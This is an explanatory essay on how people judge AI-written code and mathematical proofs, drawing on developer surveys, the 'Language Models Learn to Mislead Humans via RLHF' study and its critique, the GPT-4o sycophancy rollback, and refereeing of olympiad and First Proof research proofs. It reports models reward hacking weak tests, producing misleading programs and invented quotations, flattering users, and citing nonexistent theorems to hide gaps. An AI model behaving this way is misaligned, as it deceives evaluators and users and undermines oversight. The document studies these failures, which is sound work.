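In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* reports that distrust had risen from 31% a year earlier, while the share of developers using or planning to use AI tools had risen from 76% to 84%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the most common complaint, shared by 66% of respondents, was that solutions were "almost right, but not quite".

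The 2026 survey asked when developers trust AI. Almost half said they trust it when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. The two years' surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether trust went up or down. Both also rely on volunteers, many of whom found the surveys through Stack Overflow.

Programmers who distrust AI code do not always check it. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and so has a commercial interest in the findings, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project.

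*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found more checking in its survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, all of whom used AI. Ninety per cent said they always or often verified AI code before using it, including 56% who said always. When asked how, 78% said they reviewed it by hand, 46% said they ran automated tests, and only 33% said they had a colleague review it.

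Other answers in the same survey cast doubt on the 90% figure. Fewer than 4% said that they rarely or never verified AI code, but on a later question about how they validated it before release, 10% chose "rarely validate". Nearly two thirds agreed that developers might rely on AI code without proper testing, though that question was about developers in general, and people may judge others more harshly than themselves. "Verify" can also mean anything from a glance to a line-by-line review, and the survey did not measure how many errors respondents caught.

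Interviews with 20 of the respondents showed that the volume of code can overwhelm careful reviewers. One had used AI to generate about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, had still not opened every file. Another admitted to sometimes submitting AI code without adequate review, and a survey respondent had skipped review because of a deadline.

Developers can also misjudge their own experience. In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had known for five years on average, according to Libnanews. The developers took longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The tools have changed too much since then for the trial to show how AI affects speed today. But people who misjudge whether a tool saved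 them time may also misjudge how carefully they checked its work, and most of the evidence on checking comes from their own accounts.

### Why people accept code they distrust

Programmers can distrust AI code in general and still accept wrong code, because they judge one piece at a time and each piece they accept has usually passed some check. Suppose a model writes 100 functions, 70 of them right, and a programmer runs each on one example. All the right functions work, and so do half of the wrong ones. If the programmer keeps every function that works, 85 are kept and 15 of those are wrong. The programmer has accepted 50% of the wrong functions (the false acceptance rate), and about 18% of the accepted functions are wrong (false trust).

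Accepting code without reviewing it may even be sensible. Suppose that 18% of functions still contain an error and that a five-minute review would find 80% of these errors. If an error missed now would take two hours to put right later, the review saves an average of about 17 minutes per function (0.18 × 0.8 × 120), which is more than the time it takes. If the function only draws a chart for a meeting and an error would waste ten minutes, the review saves less than two minutes. On this view, professionals who accept some code without reading it are sensibly saving their attention for the code where mistakes matter.

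Some of the evidence supports this view. Developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey distinguished sharply between work they could easily verify and important decisions. Of the 20 people Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 19 said they developed their own understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI, and nine limited which files it could change or the extent of its changes. All 20 had seen AI make changes they had not asked for, and 12 described undoing or correcting them. One allowed AI more freedom on simple applications, and four left the coding to AI but made the main decisions themselves.

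People who use AI more also trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted the latest trends in AI* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted it in the 2025 data, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned which tasks AI does well, which would support the case for selective reliance, but people who already trusted AI may use it more.

Choosing which code to check requires a fair estimate of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Programmers can often judge both for a chart or a web page, where a mistake is visible and easy to correct. They are less able to judge them for a security flaw, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits it and may harm customers more than the developer. Participants in the experiment by Perry and colleagues would have misdirected their attention if they had checked only the code they thought insecure.

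People also tend to rely on AI more when its output is hard to check, according to research that O'Brien and colleagues cite. That makes sense when mistakes do little harm, but mistakes in hard-to-check code may be serious. Making code easier to check can reduce this problem. One of the interviewees in Bangladesh gave AI only small, specific tasks because the resulting code was short enough to review easily, and three of the 20 deliberately limited the size of changes for that reason.

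## What happens when human approval is the training signal

A programmer who keeps a wrong function after a quick check mainly harms their own project. If a developer uses the same kind of judgement in RLHF, the errors that people overlook can become more common, because training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones people approved.

### From correctness to predicted approval

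Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish true correctness, human ratings and the training reward. The developer wants true correctness, but establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. A human rating is more practical to collect and usually comes from one person with little time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that rating, such as a reward model's score.

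Suppose raters try each program on two simple inputs, and the training reward is 1 if it handles both correctly and 0 otherwise. A correct program gets 1, but so does a wrong program that works only on simple inputs. Training therefore encourages both equally. If such wrong programs are easier to write, they may account for most of the improvement in reward.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 programs before training, of which 35 are correct, 20 are wrong but pass both checks, and 45 fail. After training, it writes another 100, of which 36 are correct, 40 are wrong but pass, and 24 fail. Approval has risen from 55% to 76%, while correctness has risen by one percentage point. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, has risen from 31% (20 of 65) to 63% (40 of 64), although the raters check the programs as they did before.

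*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It is often obvious, as in Wen and colleagues' example of a boat in a computer game that kept circling and hitting the same target. But when the reward imitates human judgement, a developer who inspects a few outputs may miss the problem for the same reasons the raters did.

### An experiment with programs

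To test this, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Their model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which they had first trained to imitate correct solutions.

The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the untrained model's attempts passed most often. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those judgements at only 0.49.

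After the model was trained, ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience judged programs for 250 problems. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same problem twice. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A judgement given with complete confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

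The table gives the results and those of two experiments in which a different model answered questions about a long text. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
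| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. The evaluators also tried no less hard, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

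With only ten evaluators, the size of the effect is uncertain. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a test of the average increase gave a *p*-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The setting was also narrow, with a small model, self-contained puzzles, and student evaluators working under time pressure. Professionals with more time might catch more errors, but a stronger model might make errors that are harder to find.

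### How the wrong programs changed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The model had never seen these tests, so it had learned to handle the kind of input people tend to try.

The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its structure was clear enough that an evaluator could see it ignored one condition. The trained model's program for the same problem passed 33%. The evaluator could not follow it, wrote three tests instead, and accepted it when all three passed.

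Some familiar warning signs also disappeared after training. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, a common mistake that evaluators knew to look for. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it did not contain this mistake and passed all five tests that the evaluator wrote.

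These changes do not require an intention to deceive. A reward for passing simple tests directly favours programs that pass them. It is less clear why the code became harder to read, since the reward did not depend on readability. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a possible reason in the experiment's software, which limited each program to 384 tokens and so may have encouraged dense code.

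Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. The earlier probe may have succeeded because the first model's activity reflected the trigger, whereas the second model's ordinary mistakes had no comparable marker.

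### Rewarding correctness instead

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing all the tests, and people judged its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. A similar run for question answering rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved in both runs, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. The people evaluating the programs also became more confident and better calibrated.

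The control run suggests that the incomplete reward caused most of the harm, since reinforcement learning with a better reward misled people far less. Developers can use such a reward only where they have an answer key or thorough tests, and even thorough tests miss some errors. They often rely on human approval because they have neither.

The programming experiment is also less direct evidence about RLHF than the paper's title suggests, because the training used no human ratings and the two runs differed in how many tests the reward used. The result therefore applies at least as well to developers who train models on a few weak tests. It is relevant to human approval because the evaluators' judgements resembled the results of such tests.

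### The dispute over question answering

The question-answering experiments did use reward models trained on human judgements. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on ratings of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. When Llama 2 had been trained with the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

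Before training, the model often undermined its own arguments for wrong answers, for instance by defending one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Chandna and colleagues dispute that this came from a standard form of RLHF. They found that neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it rated the beginning as lacking the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In their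 reproduction of the original training, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the other changes were enough to stop the decline.

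Wen's team said the restrictions were deliberate, because human raters also work with limited time and information. However, the original paper does not mention the restrictions and presents the training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the text that the questions are about.

Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new answers from the rerun. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and we don't know whether these errors are more or less convincing than before. They also did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model.

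The researchers did not retrain the programming model either, although they found that its input limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The control run probably used the same limits. If so, the limits alone cannot explain why rewarding the model for passing two tests produced more misleading programs than rewarding it for passing all of them. The programming result is therefore stronger than the question-answering result, which still shows what can happen when a reward depends on arguments that nobody can check against the facts. A reward model without the passage cannot make that check, and a rater who cannot follow a proof is in much the same position.

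### Assertive and long answers

Training on approval is riskier if people approve of qualities that have little to do with correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models wrote some texts under hidden instructions to sound uncertain or authoritative, and others with no instruction about tone. Paid online workers, told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

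| Tone the model was told to use | Texts in which workers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the workers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The researchers checked roughly 60 texts per tone, so the authoritative texts may not actually have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The difference between the two groups of checkers is much clearer, since the researchers reported errors in authoritative texts about eleven times as often as the workers did. The researchers also designed the study, so independent experts would have been a better standard of comparison.

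In a related experiment, one group of workers marked errors and another rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Workers missed many factual errors, and raters cannot penalise errors they do not notice, so the small effect does not necessarily mean that raters cared little about facts. Either way, the ratings provide only a weak training signal about accuracy.

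Raters also preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem. Wen and colleagues note that a model can learn to exploit this preference in training. They cite a study in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the model began to write longer answers of lower quality.

None of these preferences comes from judgements of proofs or programs. Mathematicians may be more or less impressed by an authoritative appeal to a standard theorem than by an authoritative product description. In both cases, a rater can judge tone and length in seconds but needs much longer to check a fact.

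### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models can favour confidence even when it is only a number at the end of an answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They made two copies of the same response and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response in a pair had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

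The effect on the trained language models is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their results it lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B in nine of twelve comparisons. For example, when the model reasoned before answering a set of school mathematics problems, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. As with the Qwen model trained on correctness alone, ECE fell because the answers improved, while the stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC just over 0.5).

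The prompts in ordinary training did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward models' preference for high scores could have little effect. When the researchers added such a request to some of the prompts, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than after ordinary training in nine of the twelve comparisons. On questions about professional knowledge, with reasoning, it was 0.55 instead of 0.43.

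Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining the reward model to reward high confidence in the better response of each pair and low confidence in the worse one. In school mathematics, this cut ECE by about 6 percentage points compared with using the uncorrected reward model with the same prompts. However, the "better" response is the one that a rater, or a model standing in for one, preferred. If raters prefer a persuasive false proof to a clumsy correct one, this method would train the reward model to reward high confidence in the false proof.

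### Whether raters punish hedging

A common explanation of overconfidence is that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training teaches models not to admit it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay on language models, bases its argument on this claim but does not test it with data.

The ratings collected by Hosking and colleagues partly support the idea that raters prefer confident answers. Texts written in a cautious tone received the lowest quality ratings, and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. But the models produced the cautious texts under a hidden instruction to respond as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which changed the content as well as the tone. The share of texts that workers marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining texts tended to be shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that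 it did not know much about the drink and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that down for failing to answer the question.

A fairer test would give raters the same answer with and without an expression of doubt and ask which they prefer. Leng and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models instead of people. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording for human readers but asked how likely the answer was to be right, and a reader can think an answer less likely to be right because of a warning and still appreciate the warning.

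The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that raters dislike refusals and give lower marks to answers that sound uncertain and contain less. It does not establish that they would mark down a full answer for including a short, accurate warning about its weakest step. Some results suggest that they would not necessarily do so. Cohere's Command 52B, one of the models that Hosking and colleagues tested, was less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of rated quality.

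### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT showed that human approval can mislead a developer outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o released on 25 April that was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

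The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault, but a user can press the button as soon as a reply arrives, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

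According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline tests before release missed the update's sycophancy, and its human testers had instructions to check tone and style but not specifically sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare different groups' reactions to different versions. Like the new reward, those tests had the weakness of relying on users' immediate reactions.

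The account comes from the company responsible, and because the update combined several changes, it does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons alone. It also concerns flattery and emotional support more than wrong answers in mathematics or programming, though the same incentive could operate there. A student whose faulty proof is praised may well press thumbs-up, and so may a programmer whose new function has worked once. Feedback collected after the proof had been marked, or after the function had run for a month, would better reflect whether the answer was correct, but it would arrive much later and from far fewer people.

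## Why written proofs are hard to grade

Feedback on a marked proof is only as reliable as the marking, and even a three-line proof can mislead a marker. Suppose a student has to show that $a + 1/a \ge 2$ for every nonzero real number *a*. The student multiplies both sides by *a*, moves everything to one side and factorises:

$$a+\frac{1}{a}\ge 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^2+1\ge 2a \quad\Rightarrow\quad (a-1)^2\ge 0$$

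A square is never negative, so the last line is true for every *a*, and the student wrongly concludes that the claim is too. When *a* is −1, the left side of the claim is −2. The mistake is in the first step, which is valid only when *a* is positive, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

The student also reasoned from the claim to a true statement, which doesn't prove the claim, because false claims can have true consequences. For positive *a*, the proof is easy to repair by starting from (*a* − 1)² ≥ 0, expanding it to *a*² + 1 ≥ 2*a*, and dividing by *a*. The repaired proof has the same three lines as the student's flawed proof of the wider claim, but in reverse order, and a hurried marker may not notice the difference.

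The student made a *hidden assumption*, that *a* is positive. This left a *gap*, a step that the proof needs but does not justify. Many gaps are harmless because any competent reader could fill them, but nobody can fill this one, since the result is false when *a* is negative. A *misquoted theorem* would have produced the same false result in one line. Setting *x* = *a* and *y* = 1/*a* in the well-known inequality $x + y \ge 2\sqrt{xy}$ gives $a + 1/a \ge 2$, but the inequality requires that neither *x* nor *y* is negative. A marker who remembers the theorem but not this condition would accept the proof.

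A wrong argument can also reach the right answer. Asked for the smallest value of *a* + 1/*a* for positive *a*, a student might argue that a sum of two terms is smallest when the terms are equal, so *a* = 1 and the smallest value is 2. The answer is correct, but the principle fails for *a*² + 1/*a*, where it also gives 2 even though *a* = 0.8 gives 1.89.

A marker can reject any proof of a false claim by finding a single counterexample, without having to find the bad step. Most problems in competitions and research tests involve true claims, which have no counterexamples, so the marker has to follow the argument.

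### Olympiad proofs

Mathematics competitions were a natural place to start grading models' proofs because they have official solutions and experienced markers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes two early attempts. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found serious flaws in their proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, and no model proved more than 5% of them. Both results are now out of date, since GPT-5.5 earned a nearly perfect score on the 2026 USA olympiad.

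The early tests were too small or had too few correct proofs to show much about grading itself. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore collected 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems from six models current in the first half of 2025. Over four weeks, thirteen judges labelled each proof as correct or incorrect, and they judged 43% correct. The judges had all competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it.

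The judges accepted a proof if it would earn at least five of seven points under olympiad marking. This allowed for a small slip in a calculation or an overlooked case that was easy to settle. They rejected proofs that left out long calculations, called a non-obvious step trivial, extended a pattern without proving it, or relied on a theorem the judges could not quickly find online. The researchers had told the models to justify every step, so the judges were to assume that a model that skipped a step could not prove it.

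A second judge graded about 10% of the proofs, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of these. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each makes a mistake with probability *p*, independently of the other, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. This assumes that judges are as likely to reject a sound proof as to accept a faulty one. But when the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Suppose that overlooking errors was the only kind of mistake, and that 57% of the double-graded proofs were wrong, as in the whole collection. The observed disagreement would then mean that each judge accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs. The true figure could be higher, because a subtle error may escape both judges, and then they agree.

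Even a false acceptance rate of 9% is lower than the rate in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which high-school graduates accepted about half of the wrong answers. The judges had expert training, written rules and often an official solution, and they could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. Someone who receives a proof from a chatbot rarely has all these advantages.

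### Right answers with wrong proofs

The collection includes 112 competition problems that require only a final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues took the solutions that reached the right answer and had judges examine the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had found the right answer about equally often, so a test of final answers would have rated them nearly equal. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, leaving it with a correct proof for 59.5% of its answers.

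Some of the drop may reflect missing explanations rather than false steps, because graders had to reject a proof that omitted a long calculation even if the result was right. Such an omission matters as much as an error to a student who wants to learn the argument, but it may not matter to an engineer who needs only the number.

Other proofs contained plain mistakes. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was working with three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product is 1, and wanted to show that a certain sum *X* is at least 2. It correctly derived two facts about *X* and the sum of the three cube roots, which can be called *S*:

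$$X \ge 3 - \frac{S}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \ge 3$$

The model then concluded that *X* ≥ 2, as if *S* could be replaced by 3. But a larger *S* makes the lower bound on *X* smaller. If *S* were 6, the first fact would guarantee only that *X* ≥ 1. The inequality the model was trying to prove is true, so a judge who tested it with numbers would have found nothing wrong. Every line except the last is also correct.

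Grok 3 mini tried to prove a statement about all acute-angled triangles by working through specific examples. It attributed the discrepancies in its results to rounding errors and concluded that the statement held in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, many of them to problems unrelated to geometry, such as one about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. The citations consistently came at points where the model appeared to be stuck.

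The models were told to say clearly when they were unsure of a step or could not prove it. They admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Judges therefore had to find nearly all the failures themselves.

### The first round of First Proof

Research problems are harder to grade than olympiad problems. A problem may have several correct proofs, and a sound proof may look nothing like the one its author has in mind. Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme for the ten questions in the first round of First Proof, in February 2026. Anyone had about a week to attempt the questions before the team released its own solutions, and mathematicians then discussed the attempts in an online forum.

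OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company first considered at least five of them likely to be correct, then raised the number to six by adding question 2, citing feedback from experts both times. It later changed its mind about question 2. The initial favourable opinion therefore rested on expert feedback as well as the company's optimism about its own model, and it took a wider group of readers to overturn it.

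The informal process also made it hard to tell whose work the proofs were. The rules excluded human mathematical input, but according to Scientific American, several outside submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with a model, which mathematicians then checked. OpenAI's team sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, according to an account quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second round, the organisers decided to run all the systems themselves and have referees grade every solution.

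### Refereeing the second round

The organisers modelled the second round, held in June 2026, on peer review at a mathematics journal. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the models' training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The round tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models many times to write and check a proof. Each problem already had a human-written proof, at most eight pages long, that another expert had checked.

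Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. They saw the solutions under animal names, so they did not know which system had written them. Two or three referees reported on each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. They considered an error minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to correct it without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not receive a rating below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

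The table counts the editors' final decisions in *First Proof Second Batch*. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
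| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. Server errors prevented ProofCouncil from producing a solution to problem 6. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it, since its main model did so alone. This explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" of the ten. Timeouts corrupted several of Momus's runs, so its result is a poor measure of what its design could do.

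Some of the passing solutions were substantial. Problem 5 was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks on it. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Problem 6 came from work on a conjecture that two mathematicians had spent several months on in total. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11, using the same general strategy as the human proof. All four systems solved problem 7, whose answer was a counterexample.

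An incomplete answer could pass. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The human solution proved it for all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a connection to an older conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for other values of *p*, including a family that appeared to be new, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3. Its solution passed, although neither solution settled the question completely. Comparing ProofCouncil's proof automatically with the official answer would have been of little use, because the two gave different partial results.

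### Where the proofs failed

The referees often reported that solutions handled the routine parts of a proof in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps. One solution to problem 9 justified a line by explaining that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 covered easy material at length but the crucial step in only one vague paragraph. It asserted that the step followed from standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books and papers.

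A proof with one false step can easily pass a partial check. If it has 40 steps, a reader who checks ten at random has only a 25% chance of including the false one, and the correct steps may well increase the reader's trust. It is more efficient to first find the difficult part of the problem and read that part of the proof closely, but this takes someone who knows the field well enough to recognise it.

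Some solutions used a citation in place of the difficult part of the proof. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the result from it. The cited paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that the model had to prove. Anyone with access to the paper could easily check this citation.

ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 cited a real source but misquoted its result. The source's result held for almost every starting point, which in the technical sense allows a negligibly small set of exceptions, but the proof needed it for every starting point. In the solution, this stronger version is described as the key point of the proof, so the misquotation hid the central difficulty of the problem. The organisers noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

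ChatGPT's solution to problem 3 also depended on an unsolved problem. It cited sources for a lemma that they did not contain, and even a slightly weaker version of that lemma would be a form of an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the one the human authors had drawn on. The rest of the argument was straightforward and appeared correct.

Going by the editors' summaries, at least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these was mostly written as a full proof. ProofCouncil, for example, stated very clearly that it had not proved the main result of problem 4, and the referees found real progress in the first half of its attempt. A partial result presented this way takes the reader little effort, because there is no false claim to find. OpenAI supplied instructions for ChatGPT to work very hard and not to return until it had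 a complete proof. These may have made it less likely to submit partial results, but the test did not include a run with different instructions.

### What referees disagreed about

The published disagreements were mostly about how serious a flaw was, rather than whether it existed. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 depended on a supposedly known fact, but one of the citations for it proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it, and agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

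All three referees recommended major revisions to ChatGPT's solution to problem 10, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection because it did not prove the main technical result at all. Another found the strategy coherent enough to be worth repairing. Experts who agree about every line of a proof may still grade it differently, because how far it is from being correct depends on what the reader knows how to fix.

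Referees also differed slightly over solutions that passed. One rated ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 as essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions to the wording. The first referee had noticed that a summary of the strategy in the middle of the proof was misleading or even false. A reader who relied on the summary would have misunderstood the proof, but the technical argument did not depend on it and was correct.

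These cases do not give an agreement rate that can be compared with the 90.4% for olympiad proofs, because the referees chose between four ratings instead of two. They also worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, though they were told to make their own judgements.

Good writing was a poor guide to correctness. The referees found the rejected ChatGPT solution to problem 8 generally lucid and readable. They criticised the writing in both correct solutions to problem 6, and one referee said the technical arguments in the UCLA system's version were so interleaved and unmotivated that they were quite difficult to check line by line. Clarity is some evidence of understanding in a human author, who has usually thought about an advanced subject for a long time before writing clearly about it, but a model can write clearly about a step it has not proved.

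A correct proof could also fail to credit its source properly. Three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz. Two did not cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. According to the organisers, a human submission that did this would have been flagged for plagiarism. The solutions still passed because the rating system prioritised correctness.

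### The third round and the cost of reading

In the third round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. The results were considerably better than in June. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra, used alone, solved seven (First Proof, 2026). Every problem was solved by at least one system, leaving aside faults in writing and citation.

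The systems had also become cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. The problems were different from June's, so the scores do not measure progress exactly. First Proof describes both results as gains of two problems, which for ProofCouncil apparently includes credit for the problem it lost to server errors in June.

Writing and citation improved less than correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. A badly explained proof takes a long time to check even when it is correct.

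The fifth system, Humanize, ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Its run cost about $2,000, more than 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's, but every solution it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. A user therefore cannot assume that the latest results apply to whichever system is available, or that a more expensive run produces a better proof.

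Wrong proofs also take up readers' time. If checking a proof takes *t* days and a share *p* of a system's proofs are right, a reader who checks all of them spends an average of *t*/*p* days for each correct result. That is 1.4 times as long as checking one proof at GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 70%, and ten times as long at Momus's June rate of 10%. In the June round, referees wrote at least 44 reports on the 22 solutions that did not pass.

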